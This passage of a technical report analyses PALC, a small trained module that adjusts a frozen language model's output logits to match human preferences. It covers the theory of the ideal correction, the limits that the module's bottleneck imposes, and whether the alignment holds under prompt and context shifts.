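# Aligning a frozen language model by learned logit calibration: is it robust across prompts and contexts?

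## What logit calibration is, and what it would mean for it to be robust

Logit calibration brings a language model's output closer to what people prefer without changing the model's weights. A small trained network, the calibration module, adds a correction to the scores from which the model chooses each next piece of text. *PALC* (Lee and In, 2026), a conference paper whose title is short for Preference Alignment via Logit Calibration, states the idea most clearly. It recommends the method largely because the module is tiny compared with the model and barely slows it down. To be widely useful, though, the correction must also be robust, meaning that it still works when prompts, users, topics and situations differ from those in its training.

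### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes generation as a loop: given the tokens so far, the model predicts the next one, and repeating the step yields a completion. Within one turn of the loop the text passes through the model's layers and comes out as a hidden state, a vector h that summarises everything so far. (Every layer has a hidden state of its own; the term means the last layer's unless stated otherwise.) A final matrix, the output head, converts h into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities p:

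p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The probabilities add up to one and depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The last step is sampling, which draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the loop, so a change to the logits at one step can alter every later hidden state.

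Suppose a correction adds 3 to the logit of one token and leaves the others alone. The odds of that token grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. A token with a probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.17, while a token with a probability of one in a million rises only to about 2 in 100,000. Raising the rarer token to 0.17 would take a correction of about 12. The same correction therefore adds much more probability to a token that is already plausible under the frozen model than to one that is very unlikely. The probabilities of the tokens whose logits were not changed all shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

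### Preferences, and the usual ways of training on them

Preference data consist of prompts with two responses each, one marked as preferred. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example adapted from HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of such comparisons. A user has heard that garlic is a natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. The preferred response says it can help but warns about the smell, while the rejected one says garlic is possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. The judgements may come from paid annotators, votes on sites such as Reddit, or another language model that ranks the responses.

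To learn from such choices one needs a theory of how they come about. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The formula depends on the prompt but not on who asks, which matters later in this report.

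Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with its output head replaced by a layer that outputs a single number, until its scores reproduce the recorded choices. They then adjust the language model's weights so that its own responses earn high scores. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a model trained only to raise its score would typically forget what it had learned in pretraining, because the preference data are small by comparison. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model in training and the starting model, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

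Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Its inventors rearranged the solution of the penalised problem and found that a response's score equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, where π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model. In a comparison between two responses to one prompt the extra term cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l the loss is then

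−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

with σ for the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training needs two models in memory, where the common form of RLHF needs four. The method is not foolproof for all that: Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that DPO came out in May 2023 and that people needed until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made it work.

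### The calibration module

RLHF and DPO in their usual form both change the model's weights. Logit calibration leaves the weights alone and adds a vector m, with one entry per token, to the logits:

l′ = l + γm, where m = W_up ReLU(W_down h)

The matrix W_down compresses the hidden state to a short vector of B numbers, called the bottleneck. The function ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and W_up expands the result to the length of the vocabulary. The scaling factor γ sets the strength of the correction, and users can change it without retraining. At γ = 0, the frozen model's output is unchanged.

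Paper Notes' *PALC*, a third-party summary of the paper, gives the dimensions for a model of 7 billion parameters: a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and B = 256. W_down then has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 entries and W_up has 32,000 × 256 = 8,192,000, for a total of about 9.2 million, or 0.13 per cent of the model. A full matrix from hidden state to logits would have 131 million. However, the module cannot set the 32,000 entries of m independently, because they are all mixtures of the same 256 numbers.

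Lee and In justify intervening at the logits by appealing to superposition. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent different concepts overlap, and pushing a hidden state along one of them disturbs others. In the logits, each dimension belongs to exactly one token. The argument is sound but limited. Anyone can compute how a given correction m changes the next token's probabilities, and applying m at that step doesn't damage the hidden state h. But m is itself a function of h, so entanglement in h can still produce the wrong correction. A token can also express different concepts. "Sorry" may open a refusal or a condolence, so raising its logit is right in some conversations and wrong in others, and the module has only h to tell them apart.

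Two related techniques can be mistaken for logit calibration. One is activation steering, which changes the hidden states during generation. A recent example, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), guides these changes with a value function trained on preferences. The other technique adds a trainable part deeper inside the network. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) adds one layer and trains it with DPO while the original layers and the output head stay frozen. Both techniques leave the model's own weights unchanged, but results on them apply to logit calibration only by analogy, because their corrections pass through the frozen output head, whereas m is applied directly to the head's output.

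### Two meanings of "calibration", and the history of the idea

Most of the machine-learning literature uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model gets 80 per cent of the questions it answers with 80 per cent confidence right. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that this gap had widened in newer networks even as they made fewer classification errors, and recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the model's top answer stays the same and, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, so does its accuracy. A correction meant to serve preferences must be able to change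 the top token, which temperature scaling cannot do.

The two aims can conflict. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors between 14 and 20 per cent in preference-trained models and attributes them to "preference collapse". If 70 per cent of people favour one response, a model trained on their choices tends to favour it more than 70 per cent of the time. This tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is correct. *CATTO* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that preference objectives constrain only the relative likelihood of two responses, so the size of the logits can drift. These findings concern DPO and RLHF, but nothing in the form l + γm prevents the same drift, so a well-aligned module could still leave a model badly calibrated in the statistical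 sense.

The other meaning of calibration is closer to adjusting a kitchen scale. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Calibrate Before Use* and distinguished their aim from statistical calibration. They studied few-shot prompts, in which a handful of worked examples precede the question, and found that the answers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, depended heavily on incidental details. On a sentiment task with four examples, reordering the examples alone could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent. This was partly because the model was biased towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, near its end, or common in its training text.

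"Calibrate Before Use" measured a model's bias toward particular answers by replacing the question with a content-free string such as "N/A" and recording the probability of each possible answer. In one sentiment prompt, "Positive" got 61.8 per cent, although an unbiased model would have split evenly. For real questions, the method divided each answer's probability by its content-free value, so "Positive" had to exceed 61.8 per cent to win. Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so this amounts to a constant correction to the logits, computed separately for each prompt without any training. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made results vary less between prompts.

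Its weakness was that a correction measured on a placeholder input could be wrong for real inputs. *Batch Calibration* (2023) showed that the method fails on QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both slots, the model may treat the sentence as matching the question because the two strings are identical, in which case the measured bias is an artefact of the probe. The method involved no trained module or preferences, but a learned correction runs the same risk on a larger scale.

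Around 2023, researchers began adjusting logits to align models. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe two families of method in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*. In reward-guided decoding, a reward model scores possible continuations as the text is generated. In what they call logit rectification, the correction comes from comparing models. Proxy-tuning, for instance, takes the difference between a small model's predictions before and after alignment and applies that difference to a large model, which is not retrained. A related method, decoding-time realignment, lets the user choose the degree of alignment during generation, much as γ does. Xie and colleagues warn that any such correction can be no better than the auxiliary signal behind it, and that a small model may fail to capture what users care about or conflict with the large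 model's own tendencies.

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists two of these methods that are even more similar to PALC. CoCA compares the logits with and without a safety instruction in the prompt and amplifies the difference. δ-Unlearning learns a logit offset on small models and applies it to a larger one. Learned logit offsets are older than PALC, though Paper Notes may be right to call PALC the first systematic study of learned calibration in logit space if the claim is limited to preference alignment. PALC derives its correction from a hidden state that the frozen model already computes, so it needs no second language model. Its correction also varies from token to token, while that of Zhao and colleagues is fixed for a given prompt.

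### What would count as robust

Lee and In claim that PALC outperforms most other methods that act at generation time. According to Paper Notes, they tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset that supplied the training examples. A developer who wants to deploy such a module also needs the alignment to persist under distribution shift, when the prompts and contexts in use differ from those in training. Context here means everything besides the request's wording that can change which response is better, such as the user, the system instruction, earlier turns of the conversation and the setting.

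The natural measure is the win rate against the frozen model, meaning the share of paired comparisons that the calibrated model wins. Suppose that, leaving ties aside, the calibrated model wins 60 per cent of comparisons on familiar prompts. If it still wins 60 per cent on unfamiliar ones, the alignment has carried over. At 50 per cent the correction no longer helps, and below 50 it does harm, so the user would be better off with γ = 0. The comparison is with the frozen model because that model may itself do worse on unfamiliar material, and the module is not responsible for that decline.

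A prompt or context can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a module may handle some of them but not others. The mildest test uses new prompts of the same kind, such as a random tenth of the dataset that developers set aside before training. This test shows whether the module has merely memorised its examples, but little more, because both parts of a random split share the same topics, annotators and style of question.

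A harder test is to reword or reformat the request without changing its meaning. Zhao and colleagues tried about fifteen prompt formats and different orders of the examples on their sentiment task, and accuracy varied widely with both. They tested a frozen model without a preference module. But a module in the style of PALC takes its only input from the frozen model's hidden state h, so a format change that shifts h will generally shift m too. The shift in m might offset the frozen model's own variation or add to it.

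Robustness also includes working on new topics and tasks. Jurafsky and Martin describe an easy mistake in testing for this in instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions. Of the 1,600 tasks in the Super Natural Instructions collection, 25 are separate datasets for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 24 of these and testing on the other does not test entailment as a new task. The remedy is to group the tasks into clusters, 76 in this case, and hold back a whole cluster at a time. The same applies to preference data. Training a module on everyday advice and testing it on other everyday advice does not test it on a new topic, even if no prompt is repeated.

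In all these cases the standard for a good response stays the same while the input changes. In a preference reversal, by contrast, a change of context makes the previously worse response the better one. Xie and colleagues give the example of an expert and a beginner who ask the same question about a concept but want different answers. They write the score as r(x, y, u), where u is the user, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula above has only r(x, y). Suppose 70 per cent of the people behind the data are beginners who prefer a plain answer, 30 per cent are experts who prefer a technical one, and nothing in the prompts tells them apart. The best-fitting score difference is then log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in favour of the plain answer for every user. More data of the same kind will only bring the module's estimate closer to that value. If the text does reveal who is asking, that information can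 reach h and the module can in principle respond to it, provided the training data contained both kinds of user and the bottleneck preserves the difference.

Reversals also make the other tests harder to interpret. A good correction should stay the same when the prompt is reworded, but it has to change under a reversal, perhaps because of a single line in the system instruction. A module that is insensitive to its input will look stable on paraphrases and fail when the context should change the correction. So a good result on paraphrases is weak evidence about reversals, and may even count slightly against the module. A fifth test is deliberate attack, in which someone searches for inputs that cancel the correction or make it harmful.

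## Theory: what a correction at the output can and cannot express

If a calibration module cannot express the correction a context requires, training it on more data cannot help. Identifying these cases requires knowing the ideal correction, which has an exact formula for the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

### The ideal correction

The objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which here is the frozen model π_ref. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, a method that guides a frozen model with a small network trained on preferences, give the well-known solution:

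π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The factor Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The correction multiplies each response's old probability by a number that grows with its reward. If one response scores 2 points more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e² (about 7) when β = 1 and e⁴ (about 55) when β = 0.5.

Since a model writes one token at a time, the solution has to be translated into next-token probabilities. Let s be the prompt together with the tokens so far, and a a candidate for the next one. The probability of a under π* is the total probability of all responses that begin with s and a, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Z(x) cancels in this fraction, which leaves

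π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × E[exp(r/β) | s, a] / E[exp(r/β) | s]

where E is the average over the completions that the frozen model would write. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the softmax. The ideal correction to the logit of a is therefore

m*(s, a) = log E[exp(r/β) | s, a] = Q(s, a)/β

The quantity Q is the soft value of choosing a. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the same result as a theorem in *Q♯* and credit it to earlier work. The result means that an exact logit correction exists for any reward function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove a converse in *From r to Q*, that the logits of any language model are the soft values for some reward. They also show that when people judge a response only at its end, β log(π*/π_ref) for a token equals the change in soft value that the token causes, so a token that doesn't change the soft value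 needs no correction.

Soft value can rank two branches differently from average reward, as Zhou and colleagues illustrate with an example. Every completion in the safe branch earns 0.1. In the other branch, the gamble, 5 per cent of the frozen model's completions earn 1 and the rest earn nothing, for an average of 0.05. A correction based on averages therefore favours the safe branch, but a policy that also corrects later tokens can reach the good completion in the gamble almost every time. With β = 0.1, the ideal correction is 1 for the safe branch and log(0.05e¹⁰ + 0.95), about 7, for the gamble. With β = 1, the corrections are 0.1 for the safe branch and about 0.08 for the gamble, because the stronger penalty limits how far the policy can shift towards the rare completion.

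Setting the scaling factor γ to 10 can have a different effect from dividing β by ten. In the example, multiplying the β = 1 correction by ten gives 1 for the safe branch and 0.8 for the gamble, so the model becomes more likely to choose the safe branch, while the ideal policy for β = 0.1 takes the gamble. The two adjustments agree only where the token already determines the reward, as the last token does. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by learning the whole distribution of rewards, from which they can compute the correction for any β.

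Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. They used a value network of about a billion parameters to guide a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 69.1 per cent to 77.8 per cent with guidance by average reward and to 78.4 per cent with soft values. The accuracies are close, but the KL divergence from the frozen model was 6.39 with average reward and 2.65 with soft values. Because the guidance came from a separate language model, these results bear on the target of logit calibration, not on what a small module can achieve.

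Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a response beats a fixed reference completion equal the difference between their rewards. Bobbili and colleagues use this to write the soft value in terms of preferences alone, so the ideal correction does not require a reward model. With β = 1, the correction for a token is the logarithm of the average odds that a completion starting with it beats the reference. Their implementation simplifies this by estimating the average chance of winning and converting that to odds, which can give a different result. If half of the completions win 90 per cent of the time and half win 10 per cent, the average odds are about 4.6 and the correction is 1.5. The average chance of winning is 50 per cent, which converts to even odds and no correction.

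Lee and In train PALC's module to widen the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response. They drop DPO's comparison with the starting model because, they argue, the frozen weights already constrain the result. If the loss otherwise keeps DPO's logistic form, a module of unlimited capacity would end up with π(y|x) proportional to exp(r/β), with no π_ref term. Two equally good responses would become equally likely, even if the frozen model gave one of them a million times the probability of the other. The loss would then not keep PALC near the frozen model, so the narrow bottleneck and the short training, a single pass over the data, must do so.

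### Predicting text that does not exist yet

The formula for m* contains an average over every way the response might continue. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing this average is typically intractable, so a network has to estimate it, and small errors can accumulate. In the paper's example, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the target is the same distribution without any c. The estimate is perfect except that it overstates the value of text ending in a. If it overstates that value by 10 per cent, the error in the logit is less than 0.1, and the guided model picks a with a probability of 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5. The expected number of a's is then off by half a standard deviation over 100 letters, which is hard to notice, but by almost five over 10,000 letters. The reward is unaffected because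 no c ever appears, but the text no longer resembles a sample from the target.

A correction can also have no effect because it comes too late. In another example from the same paper, the value estimate reflects each token only one step after the model has chosen it. All candidates then get the same correction, which the softmax cancels, and the output is exactly that of the frozen model. Estimating how well a response is going is therefore not enough, because the module has to distinguish between the candidates.

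Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors are not amplified with length if the estimates are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some other target. A calibrated model always meets this condition for some reward, by the result of Rafailov and colleagues. But that reward is a sum of one log-ratio per token, so many small errors can still make it badly wrong. PALC's loss compares sums over whole responses, so its training penalises this accumulated error, at least on the responses in the data.

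The module must also produce the corrections for all 32,000 tokens from the prefix alone, before any network has processed the candidates. Zhou and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which the value network takes each candidate as part of its input. Scoring every token from the prefix did slightly worse, with 81.4 against 82.3 per cent on their GSM8K validation problems and 66.4 against 67.4 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The arrangement therefore seems to do little harm. However, their value network was itself a language model, while PALC's module is two matrices that get all their information from the frozen model.

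### Tokens that the frozen model almost never chooses

If the frozen model gives a token probability p and the target is p*, the token's log-probability has to change by log(p*/p). Rohatgi and colleagues study the largest value of p*/p at any step. They show that it can stay at 2 while the corresponding ratio for a whole response of H tokens reaches 2^H. Changes of at most log 2, or about 0.69, at each step can make a 100-token response about 10³⁰ times more likely. Small corrections can therefore greatly change what a model writes, provided that each step was already reasonably probable.

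If a step was improbable, the correction has to be large. The one-in-a-million token, for example, needed about 12 to reach a probability of 0.17. The ideal correction may not be that large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, two candidates can differ by at most 10 in m*, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the one-in-a-million token to 2 per cent at most. This limit comes from the KL penalty, so it would apply equally to a fully retrained model with the same objective. A smaller β raises the limit, but large corrections also have to be precise, because a 10 per cent error in a correction of 12 changes the odds by a factor of 3.3.

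### A low-rank change to the output head

How much of m* can a small module reproduce? Suppose first that the ReLU is absent, and write W_out for the output head. Then

l′ = W_out h + γ W_up W_down h = (W_out + γ W_up W_down) h

and the module is simply a change to the weights of the output head. The change has rank B at most, which means that it acts along no more than B independent directions. Fine-tuning by adding a product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix is a standard technique known as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit LoRA, direct weight changes and activation steering into one formula, (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb), where LoRA changes the matrix W and a steering vector changes only the bias b. They do not discuss logit calibration, but without the ReLU it is LoRA on the output head with γ as the multiplier. A developer could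 add γW_up W_down to the head, throw the module away and get the same output. "No weight update" then describes where the parameters are stored, which has its uses (several modules can share one model, and removing one is trivial), but it does not describe a different kind of intervention.

The ReLU makes this merger impossible. A bottleneck unit contributes only when its input is positive, so the set of active units depends on h, and each set amounts to a different low-rank change of the head. With 256 units there are up to 2²⁵⁶ such sets, though the hidden states that occur in practice will produce only a tiny fraction of them. The ReLU also allows one-sided corrections. Without it, a module that favours short words when some feature is positive must favour long words equally strongly when the feature is negative, because reversing the sign of h reverses the correction. A module with the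 ReLU can act in one case and do nothing in the other. Two units can still reproduce a linear response, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so a module with B = 256 can imitate any linear correction of rank 128.

Even with the ReLU, m lies in a space of at most B dimensions. Lee and In derive this bound and argue that training on preferences concentrates the module on far fewer directions. They measure this by the effective dimension (Σσ_i)²/Σσ_i², where the σ_i are the singular values of W_up W_down, which give the product's strength along each of its independent directions. The effective dimension is 256 when 256 values are equal, but about 1.6 when one value is 10 and the other 255 are 0.01. This measure leaves out the ReLU, and the bound of B also holds for random weights, so neither tells us anything about human preferences before the module is trained. The empirical support comes from their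 tests with bottlenecks of different widths.

Logit calibration can produce some logit vectors that no intervention before the frozen head can. The head maps a 4,096-dimensional hidden state to 32,000 logits, so its outputs stay within a 4,096-dimensional space. The columns of W_up can point outside that space, so a calibration module can separate two tokens whose logits the head always moves together. Changes in earlier layers have a different advantage, because later layers can process them further and make their effect depend on the text in more complicated ways.

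Xu and colleagues also varied the multiplier on interventions in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As the multiplier grew, the preference for the intended concept at first rose in proportion and then levelled off. The models' ability to produce coherent, relevant text was highest near zero and declined as the multiplier increased. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to hidden states so unusual that the remaining layers cannot decode them. This mechanism cannot directly affect a correction to the logits, because no later layer processes them. But as γ increases, the frozen model's own logits have less influence, until the largest entry of m determines every token, and nothing in PALC's loss trains m to produce fluent text on its own.

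### What the hidden state lets through

The module computes m from h alone, so two contexts that produce the same hidden state receive the same correction, even if they need opposite ones. But different contexts should almost never produce exactly the same hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in the usual kind of language model, for almost all settings of the weights, different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to next-token probabilities under the same assumptions, and adds that in practice a trained network can often recover a prompt from those probabilities. So if a system instruction mentions that the user is a child, h should contain some trace of that.

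The theorem guarantees that the distance between two hidden states is greater than zero, which leaves open that it is minute. A module of limited size cannot respond strongly to minute differences. Because the ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs,

‖m(h) − m(h′)‖ ≤ ‖W_up‖ ‖W_down‖ ‖h − h′‖

where the norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. If the two norms multiply to 10 and the hidden states are 0.01 apart, no logit correction can differ by more than 0.1 between the two contexts. Training can enlarge the matrices, but they then magnify irrelevant differences too.

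The bottleneck also discards information. W_down reduces 4,096 numbers to 256, so h can change in at least 3,840 independent directions without affecting m. Two contexts whose hidden states differ only along those directions get identical corrections, and the injectivity theorem about h does not prevent this. The directions W_down preserves depend on the training data. If all the training conversations had the same kind of user, nothing in the training would lead W_down to preserve the differences between kinds of user.

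Another reason to doubt the last hidden state in particular is that pretraining shapes it only for predicting the very next token. In a standard language model, the computations at later positions draw on the lower layers' states at the current position, but never on the last layer's output. A context that affects how a response should end, but not which word comes next, may therefore leave only a weak trace in that output. However, RE-Control, an activation-steering method on which *Pref-CTRL* builds, successfully guides generation with a value function trained on hidden states, which indicates that the states hold at least some information about the quality of the text to come. These methods do not have PALC's bottleneck, so they do not show how much of that information remains after compression to 256 numbers.

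### One word for a child, another for a doctor

An example shows how these limits affect preference reversals. A model explaining a diagnosis must choose between "heart attack", which it should use with a child, and "myocardial infarction", which it should use with a doctor. Each term counts as a single token here. Half of the users are children and half are doctors, and the frozen model gives both terms the same logit in both contexts.

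A fixed bias adds the same amount b to the logit of "heart attack" in every context. The probability of that term is then σ(b) for everyone, so children get the right word with probability σ(b) and doctors with probability 1 − σ(b). If the two groups are the same size, the average is 50 per cent for every value of b, because any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. If the groups differ in size, the average can rise while one group does worse. With 70 per cent children and the best-fitting bias of 0.85, 58 per cent of users get the right word, but among doctors the figure falls from 50 per cent to 30.

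Suppose instead that h contains a feature c that equals +1 for a child and −1 for a doctor. A module that adds 2c to the logit of "heart attack" gives each group the right word with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent. The module needs two bottleneck units, one active for children and one for doctors, because the ReLU lets a single unit handle only one group.

The correction becomes unreliable when the feature is weak. Suppose c averages +0.1 for a child and −0.1 for a doctor, and the rest of the text adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of c is then wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With the old weight of 2, the correction is small and users get the right word about 55 per cent of the time. Raising the weight to 20 restores the correction's average strength but also magnifies the noise, so the success rate rises only to 78 per cent. Even an arbitrarily large weight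 cannot raise it above 84 per cent, and would make the wrong choices just as confident as the right ones. Better performance needs a cleaner feature, which the module can find only if some other combination of the numbers in h provides it.

The failure of the fixed bias depends on the assumption that the frozen model treats both audiences alike. A fixed bias does not change the difference in logits between contexts, so it preserves any distinction the frozen model already makes between audiences. It can even correct the model's choices when that distinction exists but the threshold between the two terms is in the wrong place. Suppose the frozen model favours "heart attack" by 5 logits with a child and by 1 with a doctor. It then uses the right term for almost every child but for only 27 per cent of doctors. A bias of −3 changes the margins to +2 and −2, and both groups get the right term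 88 per cent of the time.

Prompt-based corrections such as that of Zhao and colleagues work this way. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that many calibration methods for few-shot classification are equivalent to shifting the model's decision boundary in logit space. A shift may be enough if the model's scores already separate the cases. Otherwise no shift will help, and the correction has to draw on information about the context that the frozen model has in its hidden state but does not use in its logits.

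### Are the logits really disentangled?

Lee and In support their argument that each logit belongs to one token with the derivative of the softmax,

∂p_i/∂l_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. If the logit of a token with probability 0.5 rises by 0.1, its probability rises by about 0.025. No comparably simple formula describes the effect of a change in a middle layer. As a claim about a single step, the argument is correct.

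It does not extend to the module's parameters. Each bottleneck unit contributes to all 32,000 logits through its column of W_up. When training adjusts a unit to fix one token in one conversation, it also changes the logits of other tokens in every conversation where that unit is active. Overlap between concepts can therefore reappear inside the bottleneck, which must represent everything that matters for preferences in only 256 numbers. The design does make such overlap easier to find, because the tokens that each column raises or lowers can be listed.

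The argument is weakest where it moves from tokens to preferences, because people judge whole responses. In the earlier choice between the safe branch and the gamble, let β = 0.1 and let the frozen model pick each branch half the time. The ideal corrections of 1 and 7 make the model choose the gamble 99.8 per cent of the time. This helps only if the module then steers towards the one good completion there. If it makes the first correction but not the later one, the average reward is 0.05, lower than the uncorrected model's 0.075, even though every probability moved exactly as the derivative predicts.

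Judgements of whole responses also do not show which tokens made the difference. In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) criticise reward models that divide a single score among all the tokens of a response, because such models may assign high rewards to neutral words like "and" or "the" to reach the required total. Their criticism concerns guided decoding, but PALC's loss also depends only on the total, so a gain of 4 in log-probability on one decisive word counts the same as a gain of 0.1 on each of 40 connectives. The danger is reduced because connectives occur in rejected responses too, so much of the gain cancels. Rafailov and colleagues also find that DPO, which trains on the same kind of comparison, learns to assign some credit to individual tokens. However, they studied full language models, and a module that cannot represent the decisive feature may be able to use only superficial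 ones.

Finally, a correction to the logits leaves the hidden states unchanged for only one step, because the chosen token affects every later hidden state. A module trained on a dataset of finished responses is therefore applied to text that it helped to produce. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem for value networks, which may be accurate on the frozen model's text but inaccurate on text generated with their guidance. The researchers generate text with the guided model, add it to the training data and train again. A second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3 to 83.5 per cent on GSM8K and from 67.4 to 68.5 per cent on MATH. PALC makes one pass over a fixed dataset, so its module's corrections cause a distribution shift even on familiar prompts.

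## Theory: when a correction learned on some prompts holds on others

Even a module that can express the right correction has to learn it from a limited set of examples. Whether the correction holds on other prompts depends on what has changed since training and on which features of the text the module uses.

### Three kinds of shift

Preference data combine a distribution of prompts and contexts with a rule that gives the probability that people prefer one response to another for each prompt and context. Under covariate shift, the distribution changes but the rule does not. For example, a developer who trains a module on cooking questions and sells it to a law firm faces covariate shift if cooks and lawyers would agree on the better answer to any given question.

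The ideal correction m* is then the same function as before, so a module that had learned it for every prompt would need no adjustment. But a real module is trained on only some prompts, and its limited capacity forces compromises even on those. Suppose a module can only add one constant to the logit of "perhaps", and the ideal constant is 2 for medical questions and 0 for arithmetic. If 90 per cent of the training prompts are medical, the constant with the smallest average squared error is 1.8. If 90 per cent of the prompts in use are arithmetic, the best constant is 0.2, so the learned constant is far too high, although nobody's preferences have changed. To stay accurate under covariate shift, a module needs training data for each kind of prompt and enough capacity to fit each kind separately.

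Under concept shift the rule itself changes, and preference reversals are the extreme case. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) points out that no single predictor can then be optimal everywhere. Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on the information the module receives. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of users are beginners and 30 per cent are experts. If those proportions swap and the text reveals who is asking, the rule given the text stays the same and only the mix of texts changes. If the text does not reveal who is asking, the share of users who prefer the plain answer to the same text falls from 70 to 30 per cent. If W_down discards the information about the user at the bottleneck, a covariate shift becomes a concept shift for the module.

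A small change in the rule may do little harm. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, represent a preference as a direction in a plane whose axes are helpfulness and verbosity. Rotating that direction by 10 degrees can reverse the ranking of two responses only if the difference between them was already within 10 degrees of a right angle to it, which means the user hardly preferred one to the other. On HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, scores before and after rotations of 5 or 10 degrees correlated at about 0.98 to 0.99. The paper's method has no calibration module and instead generates several responses under neighbouring preferences and picks the best, but the geometry applies to any fixed correction. Mao and colleagues add that scores can stop changing smoothly where preferences change abruptly, as at a hard safety threshold.

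The remaining kind of shift arises when a module is trained on other writers' responses but then reads text it has helped to write. People's judgements stay the same, so this is a covariate shift over partial responses, and it changes whenever the module does. Suppose each token has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a partial response unlike any in the training data. Then 63 per cent of 100-token responses will include at least one such partial response, as will 99 per cent of 500-token responses. The correction stays valid only if it is also right on such text, or at least leads back to familiar text. Setting γ close to zero doesn't remove the problem, because the frozen model also writes differently from the dataset's writers. A more direct remedy is to collect preferences on the calibrated model's responses and train again, much as Zhou and colleagues did for their value network.

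### Why training only a small part can help

A module as small as PALC's is less able than a whole model to fit accidental patterns, such as one annotator's fondness for a phrase. But it could still memorise many of its training pairs, because preference datasets typically contain far fewer pairs than the module has parameters.

A better argument is that a frozen model keeps its hidden states intact. The classic statement of this argument comes from image recognition, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new final layer, or head, on a frozen network.

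A toy case shows the mechanism. Let the correct output for an input (x₁, x₂) be x₁ + x₂. A pretrained layer computes the feature 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, which is correct except for its scale, and a head multiplies the feature by a number v. In all training inputs, x₂ is zero. Training the head alone gives v = 1.41, which makes the output correct for every input. Full fine-tuning also changes the layer's weight on x₁, but not its weight on x₂, because x₂ is always zero in training. If v starts at 0 and the steps are very small, full fine-tuning ends with the feature 1.13x₁ + 0.71x₂ and v = 0.88. The output is then x₁ + 0.62x₂, which is correct on the training inputs but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

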